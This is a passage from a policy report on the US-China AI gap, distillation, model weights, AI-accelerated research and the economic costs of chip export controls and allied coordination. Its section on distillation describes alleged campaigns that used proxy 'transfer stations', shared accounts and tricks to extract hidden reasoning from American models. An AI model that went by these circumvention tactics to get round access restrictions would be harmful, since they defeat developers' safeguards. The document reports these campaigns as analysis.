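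Methods spread because researchers publish them and take what they know to their next job. American companies now publish less. According to Fudan University's summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose their training code or the size of their models and datasets, and 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without training code. But this secrecy doesn't stop researchers from taking their knowledge to new jobs. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen 89 percent, so more of the world's expertise is now developing elsewhere.

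Epoch AI describes three ways for a laboratory with little compute to keep up with those that have more. It can improve its algorithms and data faster than they do, reproduce their innovations, or train on material that their models generate. Only the first could take it past the leader. Each method narrows the gap only if it helps that laboratory more than its rivals, because a technique that halves everyone's costs leaves a tenfold difference in compute unchanged.

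### The gap at the end of 2026

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 7-point gap equals about six months of progress.

Converting points to months is less reliable when the pace of improvement changes. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best models with published weights, a group in which Chinese developers are strongest, had trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points since January. At the long-run trend of 14 points a year, that gap would equal about seven months, but Epoch AI put the lag at four. This is probably because the leaders were improving faster than the trend, so each point represented less time.

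Other measures disagree more widely. Business Today (2026) reported Stanford's index as finding that the gap had "effectively closed" by March 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI thought the gap was widening, but The Decoder, an AI news site, noted that independent measurements showed it roughly constant. ChinaTechNews (2026), citing Bloomberg Intelligence, put the gap at a record low of 6%, and the state newspaper China Daily (2026) gave an even lower figure in October.

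| Who measured | When | How far the best Chinese model trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | March 2026 | 2.7 percent |
| CAISI | Spring 2026 | 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6 percent |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3 percent |
| Artificial Analysis | December 2026 | 18 points, or 28 percent |

The gap sounds smaller as a percentage than in months. On Epoch AI's scale, 8 points is about 5 percent of a score near 160, but it represents four to seven months of work.

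The last row comes from Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). On 8 December the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. In January the gap was 4 points. Some of the change comes from a new version of the test, which gives more weight to complex tasks and to unpublished questions that developers can't train their models to answer. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, while American companies released a series of models. In November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that the lag could reach nine months.

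The American lead therefore seems to have grown in late 2026, but a few releases close together don't establish a trend, and the next Chinese models may partly close the gap.

These rankings also leave out models that companies have not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models show little sign of faster progress apart from one jump, and that the acceleration is clear only when its internal models are included. The American lead is probably larger among internal models than among public ones. But Chinese laboratories may be holding models back too, so nobody outside the laboratories can measure the true gap.

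### Distillation as a way round denial

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions, usually through a paid API, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. For programming, it might ask for solutions to thousands of problems and keep those that run correctly. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the original distillation technique is not possible this way, because it needs information about the model's internal predictions that companies don't expose. The answers are still valuable, particularly if they include the model's step-by-step reasoning.

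Distillation weakens chip controls because the stronger model's developer has already done the trial and error. A Chinese laboratory that trains on Claude's answers gets some of the benefit of American chips without importing any.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory published in September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used intermediaries called "transfer stations" to get round bans on use from China, shared premium subscriptions among teams, and switched automatically to another route when one stopped working. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of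 data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3, announced in July 2026.

The advisory dates DeepSeek's R1 model to early 2025, but lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and its sister model V3. GPT-5 can't have contributed to the original R1, although it might have contributed to a later version of either model. The mistake makes the advisory a poor guide to how much distillation contributed to a particular model, but it doesn't disprove that the campaigns took place.

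In talks with Washington in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). The commerce ministry added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). This is at least partly true. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes a Western laboratory that lawfully trained its model with help from Moonshot's Kimi.

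Moonshot publishes its weights and permits others to use them, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors to train on their models' answers. Lambert (2026) argues in *The Distillation Panic* that the phrase "distillation attacks" confuses distillation, which every laboratory uses, with abuses such as using false identities and tricking models into revealing hidden reasoning. A coalition could reasonably try to stop the abuses, but it could not ban distillation itself without hurting its own developers.

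Military researchers in China also benefit from US models. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reported on more than 80 papers and patents in which researchers had used answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

The American agencies called distillation the core of the six companies' strategy. One US official told Reuters that the government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several.

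The technical argument against the official view is that distillation helps mostly at the start. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post from a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, says that developers use distilled answers to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, in which it practises on problems that a computer can check. The large improvements come from this practice, which the laboratory has to run on its own chips. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, says that independent Chinese laboratories distil because they lack good data, whereas large technology companies can get data from their other businesses. But the advisory also named Alibaba, so companies with plenty of data apparently distil too.

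Distillation also can't explain how a laboratory would get ahead. A follower that relies on it stays behind by however long copying takes, as the Soviet Union did when it copied Western chips. For AI models that may be only a few months, so distillation could explain a short lag even if it accounts for few of the best ideas.

A crackdown on distillation will provide better evidence. If distillation is the main cause of the catch-up, Chinese models trained without access to Claude or GPT should fall further behind. The wider gap of late 2026 fits this prediction, but American progress was speeding up at the same time, and the best-known ranking had just changed its test. Separating these explanations will take at least one more generation of Chinese models.

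Even after a successful crackdown, Chinese laboratories could still distill models with published weights. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, observes that these models are now strong enough for the purpose and may be easier to learn from because developers can modify them. They are a few months behind the best models, and many of them are Chinese.

### Published and stolen weights

Developers in coalition countries publish weights too. The advisory lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download, among the models that Moonshot distilled. Even the withdrawn diffusion rule would have allowed such releases, and the allies have no agreement on models, so any developer in a member country can publish the weights of its best model.

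How much China gains from the release of an American model's weights depends on the models it already has. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes Kimi-K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, as by far the largest model with published weights. An American model weaker than Kimi-K3 would help Chinese laboratories little, but one near the frontier could save them several months of work at once.

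Theft of a model would have the same effect. If each of Kimi-K3's parameters takes up one byte, the model is a 2.8-terabyte file, which fits on a single hard drive and takes about six hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. An American model of similar size would be just as portable, and harder for customs officers to intercept than the machines covered by export controls.

If China stole an American model, it would have what the Bucy Report calls the product, but not the know-how to train the next one. It would catch up on the day of the theft, then fall behind again as American companies released successors. If both sides otherwise kept their usual pace, the average seven-month lag would return after about seven months. A model that can do AI research is an exception, because it can help produce its successor.

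### Whether automated research would widen the lead

The best reason to expect a lasting lead is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is by METR, an outside evaluator whose staff spent eleven weeks at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

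OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 its agents, models that work through a task by themselves, completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents failed three-quarters of the time at writing the code that runs models for users. OpenAI said in an earlier post that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such measures, because research has many other bottlenecks.

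Suppose the American pace doubles from 14 index points a year to 28, while China stays at 14 and starts 7 points behind. After a year the gap is 21 points. China is then where the United States was nine months earlier, compared with six months at the start. But at its own pace, China would need 18 months to reach the level the United States has by then.

Compute could sustain the difference in pace. Cotra uses a simple model in which research output is the square root of the product of labour and the compute available for experiments, so doubling output with the same compute takes four times the labour. On this basis, Cotra estimates that AI may have made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, close to the twelvefold gain that staff informally report.

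By the same formula, a rival with as many good researchers as the leader but a sixth of the compute has an output of √(1 × 1/6), or 41 percent of the leader's. If AI did all the research, the rival's labour would also depend on its chips, so it would have a sixth of both inputs and its output would fall to 17 percent of the leader's. China's many talented researchers make up for some of its chip shortage today, but they would make up for less as AI took over their work.

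China could also use AI to speed up its research, which is not included in the first calculation. MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to develop its own software, according to the NSA, CISA and the FBI. Published models are also not far behind the closed ones. American laboratories would keep their advantage only if their unreleased models were much better at research, or if China lacked the chips to run enough copies of its own models.

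Anthropic and OpenAI are clearly moving faster, but the available figures don't show how fast their Chinese competitors are moving. METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, and OpenAI's figures describe only OpenAI. When METR included models from all developers, it found an acceleration of only 1.4 times. Other developers may be speeding up less than Anthropic, but METR offered two other explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

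Anthropic kept secret most of the evidence METR considered most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, learning its methods would help competitors, and the lead depends partly on keeping those methods secret.

### Equal models, fewer copies

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls will largely fail to slow Chinese AI because they focus too much on hardware. The record of distillation and published weights supports this argument for access to a given capability. The argument is less convincing for the use of that capability, because each copy of a model occupies chips and memory while it runs.

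If China had a model equal to the best American one, and both countries ran their models equally efficiently on the same share of their compute, China could run one copy for every six to eight in the United States. The difference between individual companies can be much larger. Huxiu cites an estimate that one American laboratory has computing power equivalent to 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek has.

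Differences in efficiency could widen the gap further. In the Artificial Analysis tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at an average cost of $1.01 a task, while Z.AI's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. If those costs reflected the compute used, and GLM-5.4 were typical of Chinese models, having a sixth of the compute would mean completing about a thirtieth as many tasks. Both assumptions are doubtful, since prices include profit margins and some Chinese models are cheaper. Huawei's chips also compare better with Nvidia's at running models than at training them.

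A country that steals or distils a model still needs chips to run copies of it. A lead in the number of running copies should therefore last about as long as the lead in chips, however long the lead in models lasts.

Extra copies of a model help with some kinds of work more than others. In Cotra's formula, multiplying research labour by 36 without adding compute for experiments multiplies output by only six. Extra copies help more directly when the work divides into separate jobs, such as answering customers, testing software or searching many networks for weaknesses. In September, OpenAI's agents already worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its human researchers worked, though Popular AI (2026) stresses in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this measures running time, not discoveries.

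China also divides its compute among more developers. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese ones. Restricting any one firm therefore does less to stop the Chinese industry, but each firm has fewer chips. Beijing could pool those chips for a military project or a single national laboratory. The Soviet Union gave its weapons programmes first claim on scarce computers. If China did the same with its chips, it could probably run enough copies of its models for its armed forces, but its companies would go short.

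## What sustained denial would cost the coalition

A lead in computing power lasts only while suppliers keep refusing to sell to China, so the coalition would have to pay for it every year. A few companies would account for most of the lost sales. Chinese retaliation would also hurt firms that have nothing to do with AI.

### Who sells to China

Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the three months to October 2026. Licensed chips for China brought in $2.4 billion of that, about 2 percent. Its forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter includes no such sales, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia might sell far more in China if both governments allowed it. Companies asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China in six months. At $25,000 each, those chips would have been worth about $85 billion, though applicants probably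 asked for more than they expected to sell.

Published figures for ASML vary widely, mainly because they cover different periods:

| Period | China's share of ASML's sales |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 36% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 42% |
| 2025 | 33% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 19% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 14% |
| 2026, company forecast | About 20% |

The figure for 2025 and the forecast come from Caixin Global (2026). The two quarterly figures for 2026 are less reliable because they come from an opinion column, *阿斯麦在中国销售额由40%降至14%，荷兰领导人真急了* (邱林, 2026). TrendForce, a market research firm, treats the 42 percent as a share of all sales, while heise online's *Lithography systems* treats it as a share of machine sales, excluding servicing.

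China's falling share of ASML's sales overstates how much business the company has lost there, because the drop comes largely from rapid growth in sales to everyone else. ASML sold €32.7 billion of machines and services in 2025, so a 33 percent share was worth €10.8 billion, or €8.1 billion if it covers only machines. For 2026 it expects total sales of €44 billion to €45 billion, as reported in 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026), so a one-fifth share would be worth about €8.9 billion.

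Tokyo Electron depends more heavily on Chinese customers, who provided about 40 percent of its sales, or roughly $6.5 billion, in the financial year to March 2025. The South Korean memory makers are exposed mainly through their factories in China. When the controls began in 2022, Samsung made around 40 percent of its storage memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix made a similar share of its working memory in Wuxi. The ban on selling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China costs them little now, because American chip designers buy nearly all the HBM they can make.

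The burden looks most uneven when compared with the size of each economy. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five largest equipment makers in 2024. Subtracting the sales of ASML and Tokyo Electron leaves about $20 billion for the three American companies:

| Country | Toolmakers' sales to China, 2024 | Relative to GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | $11 billion | 0.9% |
| Japan | $6.5 billion | 0.16% |
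| United States | $20 billion | 0.07% |

American companies sold the most, but Dutch sales were more than ten times as large relative to the economy. The Netherlands would lose less in national income than in sales, because ASML buys many of its parts abroad. Even so, a Dutch prime minister has more reason than an American president to worry about one company's orders.

### What export controls did to American suppliers

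The best measurement of the damage to American firms comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a 2024 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by Crosignani, Han and colleagues. They collected the dates when the US government added Chinese organisations to its export blacklists, then used a database of business relationships to find those organisations' American suppliers.

The share-price analysis covered 250 events between 2010 and 2022 that affected 156 suppliers. In the 20 days after a customer's listing, the supplier's shares fell about 2.5 percent more than expected from how they normally moved with the market. This extra fall reduced the average supplier's market value by $857 million, and the combined value of all the suppliers by about $130 billion.

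For sales and jobs, they compared affected suppliers with firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no blacklisted customers. They followed both groups from three years before a listing to three years after. Affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent relative to the others, and their employment by 6.6 percent. Their operating profit fell by a quarter of its average level. Banks lent them less and charged higher interest. Their capital spending did not fall significantly.

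The suppliers also cut ties with Chinese firms that the government had not blacklisted. They ended 50 to 75 percent more of these relationships than the comparison group did and started far fewer new ones, perhaps because they feared that the firms would resell the goods or be blacklisted next. In three years they did not make up the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries. The blacklisted firms found new Chinese suppliers, and their existing suppliers outside the United States gained revenue. Part of the American loss was therefore a gain for competitors in allied countries, as in the 1987 estimate of CoCom's cost.

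We can't compare the $130 billion directly with a year's lost sales. It is a one-off loss of value spread over more than a decade of events, and share prices reflect the profits investors expect over many years. The estimates for revenue and jobs may also be somewhat high, because the researchers left out 17 cases in which a parent company's first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's shares most. They did this to focus on listings that mattered to a supplier, and they report similar but less precise results with those cases included.

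The study mostly covers controls on named companies from before the nationwide rules of October 2022. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* relies on it for the finding that American firms have not found new buyers, so the two are not independent evidence for that finding.

Other estimates are forecasts. ITIF (2019), a technology policy think tank, predicted that overly broad controls on emerging technologies would cost American firms $14.1 billion to $56.3 billion in exports over five years. JPMorgan estimated that the MATCH Act would reduce ASML's revenue by 10 percent and its earnings per share by about 12 percent, relative to the bank's earlier projections. In the bank's worst case, ASML loses half its revenue from servicing immersion DUV machines in China and a third of Chinese demand for less advanced equipment (Pascoe 2026, *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*).

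### Lost sales and research spending

Critics also worry about how the controls will affect the next generation of technology. Developing a chip or a lithography machine costs roughly the same however many are sold, so a company that loses a large market has less money for research, while a Chinese competitor gains both the customers and the revenue. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that American controls are costing US firms the revenue they need to stay ahead. It also cites a study finding that controls on dual-use technology from 2007 to 2019 led Chinese firms to produce more high-quality innovations.

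ASML spent 14.4 percent of its sales on research in 2025, according to its *Financial performance*. If that share stayed constant, losing €8.9 billion of Chinese sales would reduce its research budget by about €1.3 billion.

Research spending doesn't follow sales closely. ASML expects its sales to grow by more than a third in 2026, yet its guidance for the first and third quarters put research costs at about €1.2 billion each, close to the 2025 quarterly average. ASML returned €8.5 billion to shareholders in 2025, nearly twice what it spent on research, and Nvidia returned $28.1 billion in a single quarter of 2026. Either company could lose its Chinese sales and keep its research budget by buying back fewer shares.

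The shortages of 2026 weaken the argument further. In July, ASML (2026) planned to increase its capacity for EUV and immersion DUV machines by 30 percent in 2027. By October, customers wanted even more (Gore-Langton, 2026). Most of them expect shortages to last until at least 2028. When a company can't fill its orders, it can sell the machines it withholds from China to someone else. The same is true of HBM and Nvidia's processors. Coalition customers even benefit, because they get scarce equipment sooner.

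This doesn't help every supplier. If ASML can't service machines at a Chinese factory, it can't sell that work to another customer, and machines for older chips may have no other buyer. In 2025 its DUV business did better than expected in China but slightly worse than expected elsewhere, where demand from makers of ordinary chips was weak. The research argument will also strengthen when the AI boom slows and companies again need every customer.

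ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors in October that Chinese lithography firms had made little progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). If he is right, ASML is unlikely to face a serious Chinese competitor soon. But his remark also supports the company's warning about the MATCH Act, since a ban would motivate those firms.

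### Designing out American parts

Extraterritorial controls can also cost American suppliers sales over time. If a single American part brings a product under American law, foreign manufacturers have a reason to stop buying American parts, even for products they never intend to sell to the rival.

The usual example is satellites. American companies had helped Chinese engineers investigate failed rocket launches, and Congress responded by moving commercial satellites to the US munitions list in 1999. A foreign satellite with controlled American parts then needed the State Department's permission and in practice could not go to China for launch. The European manufacturer Alcatel began offering a satellite it advertised as free of such parts. Between 1998 and 2005, the American share of global satellite manufacturing sales fell from 63 to 41 percent.

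American manufacturers blamed the rules, but there were other possible causes. Demand for telecoms satellites collapsed after the internet boom, and European firms were becoming stronger competitors anyway. The industry also sells so few satellites that several large contracts can change each country's share. Satellites take two or three years to build, so many of those delivered in the first years of the decline were ordered before the rules changed. The controls probably caused part of the fall, but nobody has established how much.

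Chipmakers would find American technology harder to avoid. The December 2024 rule can apply to a machine because of almost any chip inside it, and ASML would also have to replace its American light sources. These obstacles make the controls effective now, but also more alarming to European and Japanese governments, which could pay their own companies to develop substitutes. If the substitutes succeeded, the United States would permanently lose sales of the components they replaced and some of its power to enforce the next set of controls.

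### Retaliation, enforcement and quarrels

China's restrictions on rare earths in 2025 stopped factories within weeks, and a longer shortage could cost the coalition more than the lost sales to China. ASML depends on Chinese rare earths for critical components, according to TrendForce. At its 2026 rate of sales, every week that ASML couldn't ship machines would delay about €860 million of revenue, so a halt of a little over ten weeks would affect as much revenue as losing a year of sales to China. ASML could deliver many of those machines later, but its customers would have to postpone new chip factories.

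Carmakers are more exposed because they need magnets in large numbers. The European Union, the United States, Japan and South Korea together make roughly 35 million vehicles a year. If, for illustration, a shortage stopped a tenth of that production for a month, they would make about 290,000 fewer vehicles, worth some $9 billion at $30,000 each. Manufacturers would make up part of the loss afterwards. They would also pay for larger stocks and for magnets from more expensive mines and refineries, even in years when China restricted nothing.

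Companies also face conflicting laws. IO+ reported that in 2026 China adopted decrees threatening heavy penalties for foreign firms that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. If the MATCH Act became law, ASML might have to break either American or Chinese rules.

Enforcement is cheap by comparison. The extra $215 million that the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for in 2026 is about 0.2 percent of Nvidia's sales in one quarter. Companies also have to check their customers and keep records, which costs small exporters proportionately more.

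The harm from quarrels among allies is hard to measure. In late November 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", according to Pascoe. Washington's risk is that an angry government might enforce its existing controls less carefully. The Dutch refusal to export EUV machines does more to hold back China's chip industry than any new rule on older machines, so even a small risk to it would be serious. But CoCom survived the pipeline dispute of 1982, which was at least as bitter.

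### Paying ASML to leave China

Compensating ASML for giving up the Chinese market would take about €5 billion a year, or $5.7 billion at $1.15 to the euro. This assumes that China would otherwise provide 20 percent of ASML's 2026 sales, or €8.9 billion. ASML would lose only its gross profit on those sales, at an expected margin of 56 percent, because it would no longer have to pay to build the machines.

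This assumes that ASML could not sell a single one of the machines elsewhere, which is unrealistic during a shortage. The payment would be smaller in other cases:

| What ASML loses | Lost sales a year | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese servicing only, with every machine resold | $1–1.5 billion | $0.5–0.8 billion |
| A tenth of all sales, as JPMorgan forecasts under the MATCH Act | $5.1 billion | $2.9 billion |
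| All Chinese sales, with nothing resold | $10.2 billion | $5.7 billion |

The first row uses IO+'s figures for service revenue and ASML's 2025 margin on services, about 51 percent. ASML would need somewhat more than the table shows in the first year, because it could not immediately cut its factory and staff costs.

Even the highest payment, $5.7 billion, is small beside the money going into AI. Customers spent about that much every five days on Nvidia's data-centre products in the three months to October 2026, for a total of $107.6 billion. The coalition could afford to compensate ASML, but it would be harder to agree on who should pay, and to persuade American taxpayers to send billions of dollars to a company that made a €5 billion profit in its latest quarter. The payment also wouldn't protect Dutch carmakers' suppliers or anyone else from retaliation.

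### What a year of lag would have to be worth

The same method gives a rough yearly cost for the whole coalition:

| Cost | Who bears it | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost profit on chipmaking machines | The Netherlands, Japan, the United States | $2 billion | $19 billion |
| Lost profit on AI chips | The United States | 0 | $7 billion |
| Mineral retaliation | Mainly carmakers | 0 | $9 billion |
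| Extra enforcement | Governments | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| **Total** | | **about $2 billion** | **about $35 billion** |

In the low case, suppliers sell everything they withhold from China to other buyers, toolmakers lose only their service business there, and Beijing does not retaliate. In the high case, the five big toolmakers lose all their Chinese sales, calculated at 2024 levels with a margin of about half. Nvidia loses its recent Chinese sales of $2.4 billion a quarter, and a magnet shortage like the one in the car example happens every year. The high case overstates the cost of the MATCH Act, which would still allow many sales to plants that make older chips.

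In the 2030 scenarios, tight coordination put China about 0.9 years further behind in computing power than partial coordination did, using the midpoint of each range. If the coalition paid these costs for four years to achieve that, it would spend between $9 billion and $140 billion. To justify that spending, a year of added lag would have to be worth at least $10 billion to $155 billion. If denial added only three months of lag, a year would have to be worth at least about $40 billion to $560 billion. The coalition would also have to keep paying after 2030 to maintain the gap.

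Each year that China lags in computing power produces less than a year's lag in models. China is now 18 to 21 months behind in compute but only about seven months behind in models. If that proportion held, each added year of lead in models would cost nearly three times as much as an added year of lead in compute, or up to about $460 billion. Whether it is worth that depends mostly on what the models can do. An extra year might easily be worth more if it gave the coalition time to prepare for a model that could attack power grids or design weapons, but not if it only meant another year of selling better office software.

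### Costs that no one has measured

These estimates leave out some effects. Buyers in neutral countries may avoid American chips because they fear losing access later, and Asian data centres may lose Chinese tenants. Chinese hospitals and universities would also have less computing power, which matters even though it doesn't appear in the coalition's accounts.

Denial may also make it harder to cooperate with China on AI safety. The two countries might want to warn each other about accidents, compare tests for dangerous abilities or agree on limits. Chinese officials who think the United States wants to hold their country back have less reason to share information about their models or to believe that a proposed limit is about safety. A Chinese laboratory that is short of chips may also use less of its computing power for safety tests.

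The effect could be small, or even go the other way. In November 2024, when the chip controls had been in force for two years, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Washington tightened the controls again about two weeks later. A longer lead could also let American developers slow down for safety work without being overtaken, if they chose to. And Beijing might agree to limits in return for access to chips, although the coalition would then have to relax some of its controls.

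## Could a standing coalition be built now?

The governments that withhold chipmaking machines from China have an unpublished understanding and separate national rules. CoCom had a permanent committee, common lists and a veto for every member. Whether a similar body could exist today depends partly on how many of CoCom's advantages remain.

### CoCom's conditions and today's

| Condition | Cold War | 2026 | Better for denial |
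|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threat | Soviet forces threatened most members directly | Strongly felt in Washington and Tokyo, less so in Europe | Cold War |
| Trade with the target | At most 10 percent of members' trade | China is a leading customer of nearly every supplier | Cold War |
| Concentration of supply | Several countries made many listed goods | One to three companies hold key steps | 2026 |
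| US leverage | Aid, protection and economic dominance | Weaker over governments, stronger over firms | Mixed |
| Standing institution | One committee, meeting continuously | Separate talks and national lists | Cold War |

Nearly all of CoCom's members belonged to alliances against the Soviet Union, and crises over Berlin and Cuba kept them aware of the danger of war. Potential members of a coalition today differ more in their views of China. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Japan has moved closer to Washington because of its territorial dispute with China, while South Korea and Taiwan fear Chinese retaliation or being drawn into a war. The Netherlands and Germany face no direct Chinese threat, and NATO is concerned about China largely because China supports Russia.

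Washington has also sent mixed signals. On 19 November 2026, the day its new rule on remote access to chips took effect, Trump met Xi and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. Their joint *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026) promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and warned the International Criminal Court, which sits in The Hague, not to abuse its jurisdiction, but did not mention technology. A Dutch minister could reasonably wonder how long Washington would treat China as a common threat. But CoCom survived the agreements that American presidents signed with Soviet leaders in the 1970s, although it approved almost every exception in those years.

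The difference in trade is larger. According to Lind and Mastanduno, China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Tokyo Electron made about 40 percent of its sales in China in the financial year to March 2025, and ASML expects China to account for about 20 percent of its sales in 2026. Licensed chips for China made up only 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter.

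Those company figures are not unusual by Cold War standards, since communist countries once bought about a third of West Germany's machine-tool exports. But China can hurt other countries' economies in ways the Soviet Union mostly could not. It has several ways to stop a Western car factory, and it has told South Korea that the country may lose access to Chinese rare earths if it exports equipment containing them to American military contractors. A government therefore has to weigh the risk to its whole economy as well as one industry's lost sales.

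The present coalition's main advantage is that supply is concentrated. When Toshiba Machine refused a Soviet order, a French competitor could take it, but no other company can replace ASML in EUV lithography. The closest Cold War parallel is supercomputers, where controls worked well until ordinary processors caught up. Concentration also means fewer governments have to agree. Denmark's and Italy's views of China matter much less to a ban on lithography machines than their views of the Soviet Union mattered to CoCom.

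American leverage now depends less on economic size and aid, and more on technology. SAIS Observer's *From CoCom to Collapse* (2026) notes that the United States had nearly 40 percent of the world economy in 1960 and that the dollar made up nearly 80 percent of currency reserves in 1970. The American share of the world economy is now about a quarter, and Marshall Plan aid ended long ago. But American technology is in almost every chip factory, so Washington can threaten individual firms more effectively than it could in 1982. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands had agreed to limit exports only "under significant duress". Such pressure can't make officials enforce the resulting rules with any enthusiasm.

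CoCom's decisions applied to all its members at once. The United States now negotiates with each government separately, and the delays between governments' announcements have given Chinese companies time to stockpile. A standing committee is also the only one of the five conditions that governments could create just by deciding to.

### The case for a new regime

Three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, former American export-control official Kevin Wolf and Georgetown University researcher Emily Weinstein proposed that a core group of "techno-democracies" create a new export-control regime (Wolf and Weinstein, 2022). It would operate alongside the four existing regimes, which cover nuclear goods, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and (in the Wassenaar Arrangement) conventional arms and dual-use items.

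Wolf and Weinstein thought the war in Ukraine had shown that allies would act. Before 2022, allied governments had said their laws let them control little beyond the items on the four multilateral export control regimes' lists. Within weeks of the invasion they changed those laws to restrict ordinary commercial goods for Russia, and within months their officials had set up information-sharing arrangements that would normally have taken years to build. Wolf and Weinstein feared that this cooperation would fade unless governments wrote it into law.

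Under their plan, governments would first sign a document setting out the controls they already apply to Russia, and then agree on a charter. The first new measure would probably cover unlisted goods going to military users in countries under arms embargoes, an area where several members already have similar rules. Each member would need the legal power to restrict goods, buyers and uses for a named country, and would have to spend more on its licensing office. In return, members would remove many export barriers among themselves and be exempt from most American extraterritorial controls.

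In *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*, Wolf (2023) repeated to the US Senate the argument that joint controls would be more effective and less counterproductive than American controls alone. Since then, sales to blacklisted Chinese firms have fallen for American toolmakers and risen for ASML and Tokyo Electron, which supports his argument.

The plan's weakness is that Russia was an unusually easy case, because it had invaded a neighbour and its industry supplied nothing like China's share of the world's magnets. Wolf and Weinstein concede that few issues are as clear and that China would be far harder. Washington had already tried to build a "coalition of caution" on Chinese acquisition of technology, at a 2018 forum with 15 like-minded countries, but the effort produced no common controls. The cooperation over Russia did not lead to a new regime either, and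 when the United States needed allies for its chip controls, it reached a private understanding with two of them.

The proposed mandate is also broad, and would cover human rights, secure supply chains and China's pursuit of dominance in key industries as well as military technology. Wolf and Weinstein say the regime must not become a tool of protectionism, and that a clear mandate would prevent this. But CoCom's members quarrelled most bitterly when the United States used export controls for purposes beyond military denial, as it did over Soviet dissidents and the gas pipeline.

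### The case against a formal body

Lind and Mastanduno advise against a new CoCom, although Lind told a Texas National Security Review podcast (2025) that Biden's chip controls had immediately reminded her of the Cold War ones. Many governments were reluctant to take sides even in 1949, when the threat was greater and they had less trade to lose, so CoCom had no treaty and operated out of public view. A formal regime would now force countries that depend on both the United States and China to choose, or appear to choose, between them. South Korea might decline to join, and Washington would then have to threaten it with sanctions.

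They also expect the lists to grow. American officials under Biden promised "a high fence" around "a small yard", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. Lind and Mastanduno identify three pressures that enlarge the yard:

- China's civilian and military industries are closely linked, so almost any advanced product seems to have some military value.
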